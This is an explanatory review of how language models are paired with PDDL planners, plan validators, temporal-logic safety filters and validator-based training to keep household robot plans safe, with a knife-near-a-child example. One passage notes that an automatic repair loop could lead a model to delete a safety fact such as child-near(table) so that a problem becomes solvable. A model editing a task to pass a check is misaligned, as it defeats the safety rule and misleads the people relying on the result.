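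## Putting explicit operator models back around a language model

Language models can recognize dangers that nobody has written down, and classical planners reliably follow the rules they are given. Since 2023, researchers have tried to combine these strengths by placing operators, planners and validators around a language model. Their designs differ in what the language model writes and when that output is checked.

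### The language model writes the problem and a planner solves it

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, left the PDDL domain file, which contains the operators, to a human expert and had GPT-4 write only the problem file for each task:

1. The expert supplies the domain file, one example task in English and the problem file that goes with it.
2. A user describes a new task in English. GPT-4 writes its objects, initial state and goal in PDDL.
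3. The classical planner Fast Downward looks for a plan.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan into English, or the robot carries it out.

LLM+P solved 97 of 140 problems, 20 from each of seven domains, while GPT-4 solved 24 when it wrote the plans itself. Without the example in step 1, LLM+P solved none. Most of its failures came from mistakes in the problem file. In a domain about painting floor tiles, for instance, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, and LLM+P solved none of the 20 problems.

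A sound planner provides guarantees 1 and 2, and guarantee 3 if the domain file contains the safety rule. If the planner is also complete, it provides guarantee 4. Anyone can replay the plan, which satisfies guarantee 6. But these guarantees are relative to a problem file that GPT-4 wrote. If neither file contains a rule about knives and children, Fast Downward will return the shorter table plan, even if GPT-4 would have chosen the drawer by itself.

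Later systems repair faulty files automatically. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a validator and Fast Downward check each problem file. If either check fails, the language model receives the error report and makes a small correction, for up to five rounds. In one example, the file for a delivery task omits the road between two places, so the truck cannot move and no plan exists. Using the error report, the model adds the road.

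Most of the improvement came from training. Fast Downward could solve 9.7 percent of the validator-readable files that Llama 3.1 8B wrote before it was trained on correct examples, and 80.1 percent of those it wrote afterwards. The repair rounds raised this to 80.7 percent.

The rounds end as soon as the planner finds a plan. Every test task had a solution, so a file without one was always a mistake, but a kitchen task may have no solution. If the drawer is locked and the child is standing at the only table, the planner correctly finds no acceptable plan, but the system would treat this as an error and ask the language model to edit the file. Deleting child-near(table) would make the problem solvable. Jiang and colleagues instruct the model to preserve the meaning of the task, but neither the validator nor the planner can check whether an edit does so. This kind of repair loop can therefore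 lose guarantee 4 even though its planner is complete.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have language models write the domain file as well as the problem file. A coordinating model drafts both files and sends them to a planner. The coordinating model then reads the error logs and picks a specialized agent, which is a language model with its own instructions, to fix the syntax or look for a missing constraint. No person reviews the operators. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved with and without this system.

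| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | With agents and planner |
|---|---|---|
| Moving crates between depots | 21 | 90 |
| Delivering packages | 49 | 100 |
| Stacking blocks, with misleading names | 33 | 100 |
| Delivering packages, with misleading names | 7 | 100 |
| Finding a time in several calendars | 83 | 85 |
| Planning a day of meetings | 85 | 81 |
| Planning a trip | 5 | 3 |

The gain depends on the language model and the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 percent of the tasks in the first four categories with or without the system. On long Sokoban puzzles, the system lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78 to 20 percent. The scores in the table are also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the scores differed by up to 12 points when it judged the same answers repeatedly.

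The crate, package and block tasks come with a description of what each action requires and changes, so the language model mostly has to transcribe it. But someone who asks a real robot to put down a knife doesn't explain what PlaceOn requires. The operator the language model writes is then a guess about how the skill behaves, and both the planner and the validator will treat it as true.

### The language model proposes and a validator rejects

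In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) object that using a language model only as a translator wastes the knowledge it contains. In their design, LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes a complete plan and programs called critics examine it. Hard critics, such as the validator VAL, test whether the plan is correct. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models themselves. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the language model proposes another plan. People approve the operators once for each domain and help complete the description of each problem, but they take no part in proposing or criticizing plans.

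Suppose that the kitchen's domain file contains the operators and the PDDL3 rule that no knife may lie on a surface near a child. The rounds might go as follows, with the validator's messages in plain words:

| Round | Proposed plan | Validator's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MoveTo(table), PlaceOn(knife, table) | Step 2 breaks the knife rule. Afterwards, on(knife, table) and child-near(table) are both true. |
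| 2 | MoveTo(table), PlaceIn(knife, drawer), Close(drawer) | Step 2 cannot run, because open(drawer) is false. |
| 3 | MoveTo(table), Open(drawer), PlaceIn(knife, drawer), Close(drawer) | The plan is valid. |

The resulting plan has guarantees 1, 2, 3 and 6, regardless of how the language model produced it. The system lacks guarantee 4. If the drawer were locked, the language model would keep proposing plans until the rounds ran out, and this would not show that no plan exists. As Kambhampati and colleagues put it, completeness depends on whether the language model can generate all the relevant candidates. An engineer could find out whether a plan exists by running a complete planner on the same operators.

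With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the share of problems solved rose to 82 percent for block stacking and 70 percent for delivery. When names were disguised, it reached only about 10 percent for block stacking. These figures are for 2023 models. The claim in the paper's title no longer holds, since Corrêa and colleagues found that the best language models now rival classical planners. The critic is still useful because even those models write some invalid plans, though a better planner needs fewer rounds.

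Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. The language model is still useful when plans must pass a critic that a classical planner cannot search with, such as a physics simulator. It may also avoid dangers that no rule covers. If the domain file had no knife rule, VAL would accept both the table plan and the drawer plan, but the language model might still propose the drawer. LLM+P would lose this benefit because Fast Downward chooses the plan.

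### A rule in temporal logic checks each skill before it runs

A robot that chooses one skill at a time has no finished plan to validate. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, therefore check each skill just before the robot runs it. Their method works with any language-model planner:

1. A person writes the safety rules in English.
2. A language model translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with symbols such as G ("at every moment from now on") and F ("now or at some later moment").
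3. An expert in LTL reads the formulas and corrects them.
4. A program turns the formulas into an automaton, a state machine that keeps track of whether the robot has broken a rule or still has a duty to perform.
5. Before each skill, the program works out which facts would change and what state the automaton would enter. If the skill would break a rule, the program blocks it, and the language model receives an explanation and chooses again.

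The knife rule is G ¬(on(knife, table) ∧ child-near(table)). The rule that the robot must close the drawer after opening it is G(open(drawer) → F closed(drawer)), which prevents the robot from ending its task while the drawer is open. In one example, a robot puts a book on a shelf and tries to stop, but the filter makes it deliver the mail and visit the television first, because the rules require both.

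Yang and colleagues tested the filter with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. One set of rules covered the order in which the robot visits rooms, and the other also covered handling objects. A run counted as safe if the robot broke no rule.

| Method | Safe, room rules | Completed, room rules | Safe, object rules | Completed, object rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
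| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Filter, formulas unchecked | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Filter, formulas checked by an expert | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

A real four-legged robot, Spot, then carried out two tasks with up to ten rules. With the filter, all its runs were safe, compared with 34 percent when GPT-4 was only given the rules in its prompt. With more than five rules, GPT-4 with the prompt alone broke at least one in every run. In three further tests, the task contradicted the rules. With the filter, the robot abandoned the task, while the methods without it broke the rules.

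The scores of 100 percent follow almost directly from the set-up. The method assumes that the program knows which facts are true and how each skill will change them, and in the simulated tests the simulator supplied the facts. If the formulas are also correct, the filter blocks every violation. The row for unchecked formulas is more informative because it shows the effect of translation errors, which left up to 16 percent of the runs unsafe and blocked some tasks that the robot could have completed safely.

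The filter provides guarantee 3 but not guarantee 2, because it does not check that the chosen skills lead to the goal. But it needs a much smaller action model than a planner does. To enforce the knife rule, an engineer has to describe which skills put a knife down, but not how the robot washes a plate.

It is also weaker than the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, because it does not account for the possibility that the child may walk in after the robot has put the knife on the table. The automaton shows that closing the drawer would satisfy the rule, but not that this drawer will close.

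### The validator trains the language model

In all these designs, a weak language model needs many rounds of correction. SafeGen-LLM, by Fan and colleagues, and SLoSa, by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa: Small, Low-Power, and Safe Foundation Models for Robotic Task Planning*, use the validator's verdicts to improve the model itself. The model first learns to imitate plans that a validator has accepted. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes several plans for the same problem, the validator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. SLoSa uses these scores:

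| Verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| A precondition is false | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| A safety rule is broken | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| The plan is safe but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Valid and safe plan | 1 |

Within each range, a plan scores higher if it gets closer to the goal. SafeGen-LLM uses a similar scale but scores a broken safety rule below a false precondition.

The choice of training problems has a large effect on how often a model's plans break safety rules. Xu and colleagues keep a problem only if an ordinary plan breaks the safety rule and some other plan obeys it. The knife problem would qualify with the child at the table, but not with the child in the garden, where the rule makes no difference. When the researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on plans for problems without safety rules, 80 percent of its plans that reached the goal broke a rule.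 That share fell to 5.4 percent when the rule made a difference in half of the training problems, and to 0.8 percent when it made a difference in all of them.

After both stages of training, SLoSa's three models wrote valid and safe plans for between 70.5 and 76 percent of 200 test problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 26.5 percent, but no model in this comparison could reason in writing before it answered. SafeGen-LLM's best model reached 95.5 percent on its own test problems. At most one plan in 200 broke a safety rule for each SLoSa model, and one in 200 did for the best SafeGen-LLM model. SLoSa's figure leaves out some plans, because its validator stops at the first error and so never tested the 18 to 25 percent of plans with a false precondition against the safety rules.

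This kind of training makes unsafe plans less likely, but the network can still produce them. If one plan in 200 is unsafe, a household robot that makes ten plans a day would produce an unsafe plan about every 20 days.

The share of unsafe plans can also rise when the input changes. SafeGen-LLM's best model trained only on PDDL. When Fan and colleagues gave it the test problems in English, its success rate fell from 95.5 to 84 percent, and the share of plans that broke a safety rule rose from 0.5 to 4 percent.

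The validator can guarantee that a plan obeys the rules only by checking it before the robot runs it. Both teams tested this with SafePilot, a program that sends a rejected plan back to the language model with the errors. Success rose to 97.5 percent for SafeGen-LLM and from 74 to 77.5 percent for a SLoSa model with 8 billion parameters. In the remaining cases, no plan passed the check, so the robot would have had nothing to run. The training was still useful because, in effect, it makes the language model better at proposing plans for a system like LLM-Modulo. SafeGen-LLM's model averaged 1.16 attempts per problem, while the same model without the training averaged 4.13 and succeeded only 25 percent of the time.

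### Valid PDDL that describes a different task

Most of these systems rely on a language model to translate English into a formal description. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) measured how often that description matches the meaning of the English. It converts the model's problem file and a correct one into graphs of objects and facts, adds to each goal any facts the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs are identical except for the objects' names. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 percent had correct syntax and 94.4 percent had a solution, but only 24.8 percent described the right task. For about 70 percent of the files, a planner would have solved the wrong problem.

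A plan validator cannot detect this, because it replays the plan against the same file. The instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby" does not mention the table, so the language model might leave child-near(table) out of the problem file. Since PDDL treats a missing fact as false, the knife rule would then allow the table, Fast Downward would choose it, and VAL would accept the plan, even if every operator and rule in the domain file were correct. Writing the rule to require clear-of-children(table) instead would reduce this risk.

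Newer models do much better on a narrower task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 a domain file, a list of objects and a goal that an employee of their company had written in ordinary English. In the intended use, video game testing, the game supplies the initial state, so the models did not have to write it. Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed in the domain, and the right answer for these was to explain why. The models got between 92 and 96 percent right.

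The most worrying errors occurred when a model wrote a formal goal for a wish that the domain could not express. Each model made between two and four of these errors on the 45 impossible goals. For example, if someone asks the robot to put the knife where the child cannot reach it, and the domain has no predicate for reach, a model could write the goal on(knife, table). Such errors were common with an earlier version of the prompt, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by adding examples of why a goal may be impossible to express.

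The difficulty remains for whole problem files. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accept a file only if it parses, fits the domain and has a plan that VAL accepts, and if a second call to a language model finds it faithful to the English. Files that passed these tests could still differ from the reference file. This also happened with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, especially on problems with times and quantities. Some of these differences may be harmless, because for most domains the comparison looks for the same facts and cannot recognize an equivalent description that uses different facts.

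The choice of formal language matters too, and in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) it made more difference than the choice of language model. The paper compares PDDL with CP-SAT, a format for scheduling problems that needs no predicates or effects. As tasks grew, errors in the PDDL files compounded, while errors in the CP-SAT files stayed rare and were mostly wrong durations. For a robot, this is a reason to have the language model write as little as possible, such as only the goal in a domain that people have already written.

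### Wrong facts and unreliable skills

A correct rule also needs correct facts about the room, which a vision model may misread, as GPT-5 did in the trials of SkillWrapper. Suppose a language model proposes putting the knife on the table in one of five cases where the child is there, and the camera system overlooks her in one case out of 50. If the two errors are independent, the knife ends up beside her in one case out of 250. This is much better than one in five, but it is no longer a guarantee. The errors may also occur together, for example if the same vision model supplies the facts to both the planner and the filter.

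Xu and colleagues tested SLoSa on a small robot arm that stacks blocks. A vision-language model translated pictures of the start and goal, along with safety rules written in English, into PDDL. The validator therefore checked each plan against the translated rules, and the reported safety results do not cover errors in the translation.

The same experiment shows that a skill may not have the effects listed in its operator. In 30 trials, the validator accepted 19 plans, but the robot completed only 14 of them. In the other five, the arm placed a block too imprecisely or the stack grew too high for the arm to reach. A task and motion planner could have caught the stacks that were too high by checking the arm's reach, but not the imprecise placements. To catch those, the robot has to check the result after each skill, as PLANEX did.

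### Hazards outside the rules

A filter allows anything its rules do not forbid. If the only rule concerns knives, the robot could still leave scissors or a pan of hot oil beside a child. The training in SLoSa has the same limit, and Xu and colleagues state that their formal rules may not capture every real hazard.

A language model can check for hazards that nobody has written down. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeMem, which keeps a record of every object the robot has seen and how the objects relate to each other. Before each action, a language model uses the record to assess whether the action is dangerous. In one example, the robot has to water a plant next to a power strip. The power strip is outside the camera's view when the robot is about to pour, but it is still in the record, so the robot moves the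 plant first.

In simulated tasks with a single camera, SafeMem safely completed 59 percent, compared with 21 percent for a version without the record and at most 17 percent for three other methods. All of them used GPT-4o, an older model. SafeMem does not guarantee safety, because the language model can overlook or misjudge a danger. A setting also determines how often the robot follows the warnings, to keep the two models from disagreeing forever. At any value below 1, the robot sometimes carries out an action it has just identified as dangerous.

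A formal filter could also use such a record, since it needs facts about things the camera cannot currently see. But the record contains errors. Li and colleagues found the vision model's spatial relations unreliable, so they recalculate relations such as "in", "on" and "near" from depth-camera data.

### Rules that people can review

Supporters of formal rules can reply that the rules don't need to cover everything, because a household has a limited number of serious dangers. People can review the rules for these dangers once and use them for every task. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Greenman and colleagues that even experts check an LTL formula more easily than they write one. In the tests of the filter, this review removed the last 6 to 16 percent of unsafe runs. But the reviewer must be able to read LTL, and most owners of a household robot can't. Yang and colleagues suggest that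 a future system could confirm the rules with untrained users by asking them questions.

A language model can also help write the list of rules. When Kambhampati and colleagues applied LLM-Modulo to travel planning, they had the language model suggest which kinds of critic were needed, with light supervision from people. For the kitchen, a language model could suggest rules about scissors and hot oil, and a person could approve them before the robot starts work. Once approved, a rule would apply to every plan, even when the language model misses the danger. A person could not review the facts about each new situation in this way, because they change too often.

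Explicit rules and operators also make mistakes easier to trace. Jiang and colleagues use this to turn a planner's failure into a specific correction, such as a missing road. After an accident, such as the robot leaving a knife next to the child, an investigator could replay the plan with the facts recorded at the time. If child-near(table) is missing, the fault is in the camera system or the translation. If the fact is there and the validator accepted the plan anyway, someone has to correct the rule, the operator or the validator. If the approved plan put the knife in the drawer, the engineers need to look at the skill.
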